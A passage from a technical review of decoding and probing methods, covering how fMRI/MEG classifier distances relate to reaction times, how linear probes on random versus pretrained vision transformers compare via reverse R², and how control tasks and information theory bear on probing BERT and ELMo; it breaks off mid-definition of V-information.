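Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein conclude that the dictum is false. Their examples show that decodability can't establish what a region represents, but they don't show how often inferring representation from it leads to a wrong conclusion. As they accept, decodability could still be useful as weak evidence alongside other findings. They also don't object to using decoding to study where processing happens. For example, one study found that a grating's orientation stayed decodable from V1 while people held it in memory, which suggests that V1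 helps to preserve it.

### Linking classifiers to behaviour

If people's behaviour depends on the information a classifier finds, the two should vary together. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested this in 2007 (*Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*). As Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein describe it, participants judged the category of a shape, and the researchers compared correct and incorrect trials. A classifier could decode shape category from early visual areas on correct and incorrect trials alike, but from the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds to objects, only on correct trials.

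On the trials people got wrong, their early visual areas still carried information about the correct category. This suggests that the judgement did not depend directly on the category pattern there. But LOC gets most of its visual input through those areas, so the task must still depend on their activity in some way.

If a classifier resembles the brain's decoder, its output should also predict which mistake a person makes. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (2021) summarises an experiment by Woolgar and colleagues that found this pattern in certain frontal and parietal regions, but not in other parts of the brain.

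Comparing right and wrong trials says little about tasks that people almost always get right. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, set out a method that uses reaction times instead. They call it the neural distance-to-bound approach. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b has its boundary where w·x + b = 0, and the distance of a brain pattern x from this boundary is

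distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The method borrows from signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Suppose animate objects produce evidence centred on +m and inanimate objects evidence centred on −m, both with standard deviation σ. If the two categories are equally common, the log odds that an item with evidence e is animate are 2me/σ². The boundary between the categories is at e = 0, so the size of the log odds is proportional to the item's distance from it. When m and σ are both 1, an item half a unit from the boundary is 73% likely to belong to the category on its side, and an item two units away is 98% likely to.

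People respond more slowly when the evidence is weaker. If the brain decides much as the classifier does, patterns farther from the classifier's boundary should go with faster responses, so distance and reaction time should be negatively correlated. Checking for this correlation tests the proxy reading directly. Accuracy alone does not guarantee the correlation, because a classifier that placed every animate object at the same distance from its boundary could be perfectly accurate and still not predict which ones people recognise fastest.

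### Animate and inanimate objects

Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues (2014), in *Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance*, first tested the prediction on existing fMRI data for 92 images of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. They trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate objects from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region strongly associated with object recognition. A different group of people sorted the same images as quickly as they could. People tended to sort an image faster the further it was from the classifier's boundary, but this relationship came from the animate images.

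Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015) then used MEG to find out when the relationship appears (*Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*). They analysed data from 29 participants who saw 12 animate and 12 inanimate objects. In some blocks the participants categorised the objects, and in others they judged whether a letter on top of the image was a vowel or a consonant.

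Animacy became decodable 60 milliseconds after an image appeared, and decoding peaked between 120 and 240 milliseconds. Even then, the classifier's sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.61, which corresponds to roughly 62% accuracy if its errors are balanced. The participants were right 92% of the time, so a classifier limited to MEG signals clearly missed a lot as a stand-in for whatever their brains were doing.

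Its distances still predicted people's reaction times at many moments from 60 milliseconds onwards. This held even when the MEG data came from the letter task, so the relationship didn't depend on people preparing an answer about animacy. As one would hope, the distances did not predict how quickly people judged the letters.

Distance did not significantly predict reaction time between 160 and 180 milliseconds, in the middle of the best period for decoding. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson suggest that the brain might not be using the decodable information at that point. This is weak evidence, because the same result could occur if the brain were using the category. The two categories were still well separated, but the animate images' distances had become similar, leaving little variation to correlate with reaction time.

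Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, mapped both measures across the brain. They used fMRI data from two groups of 15 people. One group saw the 92 images, and the other saw a new set of 118. For each way of dividing the images, 50 people supplied reaction times online. The table lists every division that was decodable anywhere in the brain.

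| Division | Images | Voxels where decodable | Voxels where distance predicts reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 92 | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, none for inanimate |
| Human or animal | 92 | 4,863 | none |
| Face or body | 92 | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Animate or inanimate | 118 | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, none for inanimate |
| Food or not food | 118 | 1,092 | none for food, 154 for not food |

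Animacy was decodable along the whole ventral stream, the pathway that runs from the early visual areas towards the temporal lobe. Distance predicted reaction time in a larger share of each area further along the pathway. In the second group, whose scans covered the whole brain, animacy was also decodable from the prefrontal cortex, but there was no evidence that distance there was linked to reaction times. The strongest average correlations for animate objects, out of thousands of voxels, were −0.38 and −0.34, so distance accounted for at most about 14% and 12% of the variation in reaction times.

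The one-sided results are a problem for the proxy reading, because a linear classifier treats the two sides of its boundary alike, so distance should predict reaction times on both. One explanation is that people look for signs of an animate object and answer "inanimate" if they don't find any. Grootswagers and colleagues expected this asymmetry to disappear for faces and bodies, since neither category is just the absence of the other, but it didn't. They suggest that people might still have treated the task as "face or not face". If so, people decided by searching for one category, and the classifier captures at best half of that decision.

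### Scenes

Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, applied the method to photographs of places. Their 29 fMRI participants saw 60 scenes, half man-made and half natural, in six categories such as beaches, forests and bedrooms. Their only task was to press a button when a central cross turned red. Two other groups, of 30 and 31 people, provided reaction times for sorting the scenes as man-made or natural and for recognising the specific categories.

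The researchers could decode both kinds of category from all three regions they had chosen in advance: the early visual cortex, LOC, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds strongly to scenes. Distance predicted reaction times for both tasks in the early visual cortex and LOC, but for neither task in PPA (p = 0.49 and p = 0.30). Two other scene-selective areas, the occipital place area and the retrosplenial cortex, gave results like PPA's.

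Surprisingly, the areas best known for processing scenes had no detectable link to behaviour. Singer and colleagues suggest that people identified the scenes from the objects in them, while PPA deals more with spatial layout. They note that some earlier studies found the reverse, with a link in PPA and none in the early visual cortex. Some of those studies flashed each scene for under 50 milliseconds, which may have forced people to rely on layout, whereas this study showed each scene for half a second. PPA may also have a weaker link that the study missed. Finding a significant link in one region but not in another doesn't establish that the regions differ.

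A finer-grained searchlight analysis linked mostly different voxels to reaction times in the two tasks. Only 13% of the voxels that predicted reaction times for man-made and natural scenes also predicted them for the specific categories. A map of where scene categories are decodable wouldn't show this difference, because decoding worked throughout the visual pathways for both tasks. The analysis also found an area in the right occipital cortex where larger distances went with slower responses, the opposite of what the method predicts. The researchers suggest that a biased classifier boundary or extra processing of difficult images could explain this.

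The 30 people who sorted man-made and natural scenes also reported the colour of a cross on top of each scene, a task for which the scene was irrelevant. They were slower when the scene had a large distance in the early visual cortex or LOC. Scenes that were easy to categorise apparently distracted them, so information about the scene probably affected their behaviour by making them worse at the task. That information would not meet Harding's Use criterion for the colour task, because removing it should make people faster.

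### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation with reaction times is better evidence for the proxy reading than accuracy alone. It shows that images that are easy for the classifier also tend to be easy for people, which training on category labels does not guarantee. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein recommend such evidence for moving beyond the dictum, though they don't think the existing results are enough to establish what a region represents.

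The main weakness is that a region can share this ordering of images without contributing to the decision. Suppose an image's clarity affects two regions equally, and each region adds independent noise with the same variance as the clarity. Reaction times depend only on the first region and fall linearly as its distance grows. If researchers measure brain activity and reaction times on the same trials, the first region's distances will correlate with reaction times at −1 and the second region's at −0.5, so they can tell which of the two the decision uses.

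But the fMRI studies of objects and scenes took reaction times from people other than those they scanned. The noise in one person's brain can't affect another person's response, so both regions would correlate at −0.5, and the method could not tell them apart. The MEG study used the same people for both measurements but averaged across people before computing the correlation, which removes most of the trial-by-trial variation that could have helped.

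Grootswagers and colleagues found correlations in V4, an intermediate visual area. They point out that the decision might draw on V4 directly, or on later areas that receive V4's ordering of the images. In the MEG data, some correlations appeared after 380 milliseconds, while the average response took 469 milliseconds. Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson think these later correlations probably reflect activity that continued after people had decided.

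The correlation also doesn't show which property underlies it. *Using neural distance to predict reaction time* (2019) points out that the earlier animacy experiments had not controlled for visual features such as shape. If animals with typical animal shapes are both easier to recognise and further from the boundary, the brain might be relying on shape. In the scene study, the middle layers of image-recognition networks best accounted for the link between distances and reaction times, which suggests that the link depends on features of medium complexity, such as texture or curvature. Both the participants and a classifier trained on the labels "man-made" and "natural" may well have relied on those features.

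A missing correlation is also inconclusive. Ritchie and Carlson stress that the brain may use the information in a way the method doesn't model. For instance, some successful psychological theories hold that people categorise a new item by comparing it with many remembered examples, which doesn't require a flat boundary between categories. PPA's null result for scenes would be compatible with such a process.

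All of these ambiguities arise because the studies observe the brain without changing it. Grootswagers and colleagues propose magnetically stimulating the areas on their maps next, and cite a 2006 experiment in which electrical stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex influenced how subjects categorised faces. Stimulation would distinguish the two regions in the example above, since disturbing the second would not affect reaction times. But Harding's control condition requires that stimulation leave other information intact, because disrupting V1 would ruin performance on almost any visual task, whatever V1 represents.

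## Scene properties in random and pretrained vision networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, a control that neuroscientists don't have. When Alain and Bengio did this with handwritten digits, a few random layers made the digits easier for the probe to classify. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a linear probe will succeed for almost any smooth property on a random network with enough units. They propose other measurements that might distinguish trained networks from random ones.

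### Why a wide random network passes

Each unit of a network computes some function of the input x, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions. In a random network, the functions are random. A simple example is cos(w·x + b), where w and b are drawn at random and then fixed. We write ψ_ω(x) for such a function, where ω denotes its random parameters.

The argument comes from classical work on random features. It assumes that the draws are independent and that no function ever exceeds some size K. It also assumes that the property z is smooth, in the sense that it equals an average over all the functions the draw could produce:

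z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

The coefficients β(ω) must have a mean square of at most R². A small R is enough for a property that varies gently with the input, but a property that flips with tiny changes in the input needs a large R or has no such formula.

Now suppose the network has d random units. A probe can give unit i the weight β(ω_i)/d. Its output is then the average of d independent terms, each with expected value z(x), so the errors tend to cancel out. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. For k properties, a total squared error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires no more than

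d = kK²R² / (εδ)

units. Nobody has to train the network at any step.

The result guarantees that good weights exist, but a researcher still needs enough labelled examples to find them. It may also require more units than real networks have. For a single property with K = 1 and R = 3, the formula gives 18,000 units for a squared error below 0.01 with 95% probability. The vision transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues studied have between 384 and 1,024 units. Tighter bounds exist, but only experiments can show whether real networks are wide enough.

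### Linear world models and reverse R²

Kutluozen and colleagues describe two kinds of network from which a probe could read the same properties equally well. In a "linear world model", the properties account for most of the variation in the activations. In a "kernel machine", the activations contain very many nonlinear functions of the input, and the properties are just some of the things a weighted sum can extract from them.

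The formal definition splits the activation into two parts and a constant μ:

h = Wz̃ + μ + ε

Here z̃ holds the properties, transformed so that they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The residual ε is the rest of the activation and must be uncorrelated with the properties. The network is a linear world model with residual level σ² if the variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. The definition sets no cut-off for σ², so being a linear world model is a matter of degree. In the strictest case, σ² is 0 and the activation is a linear function of the properties.

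R² is a standard score for numerical predictions, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Forward R² is the score of a linear probe that predicts the properties from the activation. Reverse R² is the score of a linear model that predicts the activation from the properties:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where ĥ(z) is the best linear prediction. It equals the share of the activations' variance that the properties account for linearly, and a network with residual level σ² scores at least 1/(1 + σ²). The measure comes from Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, who used it to compare vision networks with the visual cortex of monkeys. Predictions between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, but predictions between a monkey and a network did not.

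An example from *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) shows how far the two scores can diverge. Let x be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let an activation have two units that hold x and M(x² − 1). A probe can read x from the first unit, so forward R² is 1 for any M. The second unit is uncorrelated with x and has variance 2M², so reverse R² is 1/(1 + 2M²), which is 33% when M is 1 and 5% when M is 3. Both units depend only on x, so a low reverse R² may mean that the activation encodes the property along a curve, rather than that it mostly encodes something else.

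Reverse R² also has a ceiling. A linear model's predictions from k independent properties can vary along at most k directions in the space of activations, so they can't explain more variance than the first k principal components (the k directions of greatest variation). Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report reverse R² as a share of this ceiling.

They add two diagnostics. Spectral concentration is the average fraction of variance in the k leading components that the properties explain, after the components are rescaled to have equal weight. The transfer test scores a probe under different conditions from those it was trained under. A strict linear world model should do well on all three diagnostics, while a kernel machine can fail all three and still have a forward R² near 1.

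### A simulation with two hidden variables

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on small networks where they knew the right answer. They drew two hidden variables between −1 and 1, converted them into 256 fixed random cosines, and fed these to a two-layer network. They left some networks random and trained others to recover the hidden variables through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

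The forward R² of the random networks approached 1 at a width of about 100 units, and beyond that width it no longer separated them from the trained networks. At 1,024 units, forward R² was 1.000 for all three kinds of network, but reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, 0.78 for those trained without it, and about 0.2 for random ones. The other diagnostics separated random from trained networks less well at this width. Random networks reached 0.71 on spectral concentration. Probes trained on central values of the hidden variables and tested on outer ones scored 0.89 on random networks and about 1 on trained ones.

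Weight decay matters because a readout needs large weights to extract a variable from a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Penalizing large weights therefore favours networks in which the hidden variables produce a lot of variation. But both trained networks end in a linear readout that recovers the variables, so a linear probe is an excellent proxy for the downstream system in both. The gap between 0.99 and 0.78 comes from the weight penalty, not from any difference in whether the networks use the variables.

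Kutluozen and colleagues expected the random networks' reverse R² to fall towards zero as the networks got wider, and they attributed the plateau near 0.2 to the networks' finite size. The plateau probably has a simpler explanation. The units of a random layer all come from the same distribution, so extra units add explained and unexplained variance in the same proportion. The hidden variables already linearly explain about 25% of the variance in the cosines that enter the network.

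### Six pretrained vision transformers

To test real networks, the researchers generated 10,000 cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, and drew them in two styles, an underwater world and a Western. They probed six pretrained transformers for the 12 numbers that specify the figures' positions. Three are different sizes of Meta's DINOv3, which learned from images without labels. The others are its predecessor DINOv2; DeiT, which learned from labelled images; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They also probed an untrained copy of each transformer, with the same architecture and random weights.

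At first, a probe on the middle-sized DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.88, against 0.33 for a probe on its random copy. Much of that gap came from the fixed penalty on large probe weights. The random copy's activations vary so little that a probe needs large weights to read them. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.66.

The table uses this fairer method and averages over the two styles. Each cell gives the pretrained network's result followed by its random copy's. The last column is the correlation between true positions and the predictions of a probe trained on the other style.

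| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, middle | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
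| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 | not tested |

The random copies of DINOv3 become easier to decode as their width increases from 384 to 768 to 1,024 units, as the theorem would suggest, although the largest is also deeper. Every pretrained transformer has a much higher reverse R² than its random copy. Even so, a value of 0.188 means that the residual has over four times the variance that the positions explain. Spectral concentration shows a similar pattern, at 0.26 for the middle-sized pretrained DINOv3 and 0.03 for its random copy.

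In the bottom row of the table, a probe on the image itself, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, recovers the positions almost perfectly. The positions also take up a larger share of the ceiling in the pixels than in any of the networks in the table. So the pretrained networks preserve the positions better than the random networks, which scramble them, but don't make them more accessible than they already were in the image.

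Kutluozen and colleagues consider the transfer between styles their strongest evidence that pretraining matters. When they averaged the middle-sized DINOv3's activations over all parts of the image, the correlation was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for the random copy. Pretraining added about 0.4 in both cases. For the animals' positions, the random copy didn't transfer at all.

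But correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, and these were severe. With the activations from the table, the transferred probe's predictions were far worse than guessing the average (an R² of −58.8). The researchers rescaled the predictions using half the images in the new style, which raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A downstream system with fixed weights couldn't make this correction for each new style. If some system did read positions correctly in both styles, these probes would be poor stand-ins for it.

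On plainer images, reverse R² can be higher for the random network. For dSprites, a standard set of simple white shapes, the random copy of DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained version only 0.09, although the shapes' properties were easier to decode from the pretrained version (0.42 against 0.16). The random copy's activations vary along only about two directions, and most of that variation follows the properties of the shape. On another benchmark, 3D Shapes, which network scored higher depended on how the researchers encoded the properties as numbers. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained networks scored much higher, at 28–36% of the ceiling against 7–11% for random ones.

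### What a random baseline adds to the locator reading

A linear probe can locate information in a random copy of DINOv3, as it can in the untrained digit network. A researcher could map the layers where positions are easiest to extract, but the map would describe only the architecture and the images.

Probe performance on the random copy depends heavily on the property. In an earlier set of cartoon faces, Kutluozen and colleagues could decode a face's position, size and skin colour from a random network as well as from the pretrained one. For small details such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, the random network's R² was at most 0.23, against 0.67 to 0.99 after pretraining. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes for drug-likeness in a network that designs molecules scored 0.581 before training and 0.586 after it, so their success was no evidence that the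 network had learned any chemistry. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), by contrast, probes on an untrained language model had a median accuracy of 65%, which rose to 99.8% by the first checkpoint in training.

Researchers therefore need a baseline before they can call a property learned. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input does the same job. The positions in the cartoon scenes don't meet this criterion, because a linear probe on the pixels works better than one on any of the transformers. But the pixel probe has 3,072 inputs from the shrunken image, while the probe on the middle-sized DINOv3 has only 768. For cases like this, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the network with a random function of the input, much as control tasks compare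 real labels with random ones. DINOv3 passes this comparison, scoring 0.91 against 0.66 for the random function.

The two tests measure different things. Positions are already accessible in the image, and DINOv3 does better than a random network at keeping them accessible while it compresses the image. ResNet-50, by contrast, makes object classes accessible for the first time.

None of this supports the view that a probe stands in for the network's own decoder. The researchers took activations from the final block of each transformer, before any task-specific layers, so there was hardly any downstream system for a probe to resemble.

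### The encoding probe

Reverse R² treats all the properties as one group. In *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026), Shen, Bentum and colleagues use the same reversal to compare properties with each other. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a network's activations from several sets of properties at once. They then remove one set, refit the regression, and measure how much less variance it explains. This drop is what that set contributes beyond the others.

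An ordinary probe can't show which of two properties shapes a network's activations more. In wav2vec2, a speech model, Shen and colleagues could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because the numbers of speakers and sounds differ and the two tasks aren't equally difficult. The encoding probe suggested that speech sounds contributed more to the activations than the speaker's identity, even though the ordinary probe identified the speaker more accurately.

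The contrast was sharper in a version of wav2vec2 that the researchers had trained further to recognise speakers. In its top layers, the full set of properties explained nearly all the variance, but without speaker identity, the rest explained almost none. Removing information about speech sounds made hardly any difference, yet ordinary probes could still decode the sounds from those layers at well above the baseline rate.

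The method can also help separate correlated properties. A probe for part of speech may succeed just by recognising particular words, since many words nearly always belong to one category. Shen and colleagues used regression to predict BERT's activations from both grammatical labels and a fastText embedding, a list of 100 numbers for each word. Removing the labels made the predictions worse, so the labels added information that the embedding did not provide. That information may not have been purely grammatical, because the embedding is an incomplete record of the word. A linear classifier could predict part of speech from it only 63% of the time.

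Larger sets of properties have an advantage in this kind of comparison. When the researchers compressed the 100 numbers per word to 25, the size of their acoustic set, the measured contribution of word identity fell to 57% of its original value. They therefore trusted comparisons of one set across models more than rankings of sets within a model.

### A small share of variance can still matter

Speech sounds account for very little variance in the speaker-recognition model's top layers. The encoding probe can't establish whether the model uses them, because Shen and colleagues never changed an activation to see what happened to the output.

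Experiments by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* show why the inference is unsafe. They trained small networks to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and their final step read both linearly from the same layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%.

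In the 2024 experiments, the researchers tested whether the network used this information by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference between its typical activations for "odd" and "even". This reversed the network's hard answers without changing the easy ones, and it required a smaller shift in the activations than reversing the easy answers did. The network clearly relied on a direction along which its activations varied very little. The imbalance in variance also depended a lot on the order of learning, since it shrank when the researchers taught the hard answer first. Even before training, when the network was still random, a probe could read the easy answer, the one with the largest share of variance, with at least 98% accuracy.

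A more general reason to separate variance from use is that variance depends on a unit's scale. Multiplying one unit's values by ten and dividing the next layer's weights on that unit by ten doesn't change any of the network's outputs or the forward R² of a probe with no penalty on its weights, but it can change reverse R² greatly.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on the diagnostics rule out only a strict linear world model of the chosen properties, not other structure. Li and colleagues use the term "world model" more loosely, for any case in which a simple function maps the activation to a simplified state of the world, even if that state accounts for little variance. They treat causation as a separate question. Kutluozen and colleagues predict that, in networks that fail their diagnostics, steering with a probe's direction will work on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar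 ones. They haven't yet tested this.

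## Sentence structure in BERT and the choice of probe

Comparing a trained network with a random one keeps the probe fixed and changes the activations. Researchers who study language models have also trained different kinds of probe on the same activations, and where a property is easy to extract has sometimes depended on the probe. Anyone using a probe to locate information therefore has to choose a kind of probe, and researchers have disagreed for years about how to choose.

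### Syntax in the middle layers

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the usual source for the claim that syntax is easiest to extract from BERT's middle layers. It probed the 24-layer BERT for eight kinds of linguistic label, including parts of speech, grammatical links between words, and coreference (such as whether "him" and "the hurt man" refer to the same person). The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. Each probe received only the activations at the words it had to label, so information about the rest of the sentence could reach it only through BERT.

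Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, so Tenney and colleagues did not train a separate probe on each one. They let each probe read a weighted average of all the layers:

h_mix = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

Here h₀ is the word's embedding, before BERT takes context into account, and γ is an overall scale. The weights s₀ to s₂₄ are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns them during training. A large weight suggests that the layer was useful to the probe. A second measure comes from training one probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recording how much each extra layer improved the score.

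Both measures put the tasks in the same order, with parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. But the weights clustered in layers 9 to 20, while for many tasks the score improved most in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues think the scores rose early because a probe can guess many easy cases from shallow cues. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0. So "the middle layers" describes where the weights clustered, and the score gains alone would have pointed to the early layers.

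*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the analysis on a Dutch version of BERT and on multilingual BERT. The weights again formed smooth curves that declined in the final layers, though they peaked earlier in the multilingual model.

Tenney and colleagues also followed single sentences through the 12-layer version of BERT, including one that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes given only the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Given more layers, they identified it as the thing that got "smoked", and then labelled it as an organisation, the sports team. The paper describes this as the model revising an earlier decision. That description relies on the proxy reading, because the labels come from the probes. On the locator reading, the example shows only that the right label becomes easier to extract in later layers.

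### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the activations and how much from the probe's own ability to learn. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. Their control task is the random-label check that Harding discusses. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

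A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real tags (97.3%), but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and raised its selectivity to 16.6. On the harder task of finding which word governs which, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better with random rules than with real grammar (93.0% against 92.3%). Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

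Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. The table gives results for the linear part-of-speech probe. The first row is a baseline in which an untrained network combines ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

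Probes are more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from layer 1, so a probe there can rely on word identity, whereas a probe on layer 2 has to rely more on the part-of-speech information ELMo encodes. But for grammatical links, one of their two probes was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2).

The table also shows a weakness of control tasks. The same linear probe's accuracy on random labels ranges from 65% to 76% depending on the activations, even though this accuracy is supposed to measure the probe, since only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a similar problem with a prompt-based probe, which got 74.48% on random tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

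Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at lookup. A layer can also score lower on selectivity only because word identity is easy to read from it, which is a problem for using probes to locate information.

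Researchers still use control tasks, which Barez and colleagues present as the standard baseline for probe accuracy, and have adapted them to new kinds of label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper's control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This control is easier to interpret than one that assigns random tags to words, because it rules out one specific shortcut.

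### Why an unrestricted probe locates nothing

The 2020 paper by Pimentel and colleagues contains a more basic challenge to layer-by-layer maps, in its proof that BERT's activations carry as much information about a property as the sentence does. The proof starts from the data-processing inequality, the rule that computation can't add information. Let S be a sentence, Z a property of it, and h the full set of activations that BERT computes for S at some layer. Then

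I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; h)

Now suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same activations. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and the space of activations is continuous. Someone could then in principle work backwards from h to S. Working backwards is also a computation, so

I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; S)

The two quantities must therefore be equal at every layer. A perfect probe with no restrictions would get the same score at each one, and that score would reflect the language rather than BERT.

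Real probes never reach this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep probes for each setting, kept the best, and compared BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context. Since BERT's activation for a word identifies the word, it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the one on fastText left 0.23. Where the estimate for BERT was lower, the gap must reflect how hard it was to train the probes, which is again a matter of accessibility, and not a difference in information. For grammatical links BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

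Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to measure information should always use the best-performing probe. They argued that simple probes need some other justification, such as showing how easy the information is to extract, and noted that hardly anyone had defined "easy."

### A perfect probe at every layer

A linear probe's accuracy can also be flat across layers if the property is easy enough to detect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. The model received two kinds of text-only question. One describes a walk and asks whether it ends where it began, and the other asks for the value of a logical expression. A linear probe on all 4,096 units distinguished the two kinds with 100% accuracy at each of the 32 layers.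 This is unsurprising because they use different words, and it doesn't indicate which layers to examine.

They then tried a much more restricted probe. It used only one number from each activation, the activation's position along a fixed direction, which was the difference between the model's average text embedding and its average image embedding. This probe's accuracy averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6, 98% over layers 7 to 15, and 68% over the remaining layers, which narrowed the search to the first half of the network.

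To find out which layers mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed this direction from the activations one layer at a time. The effect was largest at layer 5, where accuracy on the walking questions fell by 27.6 points while accuracy on the logical expressions rose by 5.6. Accuracy on the walking questions fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, and by at most 6 at layers 0 to 4. The one-dimensional probe was perfect at layer 5, but it did about as well at many layers where removing the direction had less effect, so its accuracy alone could not have singled out layer 5.

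Even the narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe did not beat the average of 22 random directions by more than 1.45 standard deviations at any layer. The probe also had to identify the type of question, while the ablation tested whether the model could answer it, and there is no strong reason to expect the two results to peak at the same layer. Ablation lowered accuracy on the walking questions from 42.0% to 14.4%, but both figures are below what guessing would get on a yes-or-no question, so part of the drop may reflect damage to the model's ability to give a usable answer at all.

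In a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the one-dimensional probe would have been misleading. At layer 8, random directions distinguished the two kinds of question 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 54.0% for the text–image direction. Yet removing the text–image direction at that layer cut accuracy on a task about coloured objects by 75.7 points, while barely changing accuracy on a logic task. The probe and the ablation used different tasks, so the comparison is not clean.

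### Information for a particular kind of decoder

If unrestricted probes can't distinguish between layers, a measure of accessibility has to specify which decoders are allowed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines such a measure, called V-information. The paper's motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they don't help anyone who can't decrypt them.

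Let V be a set of allowed decoders. The V-information that an activation h carries about a property Z is

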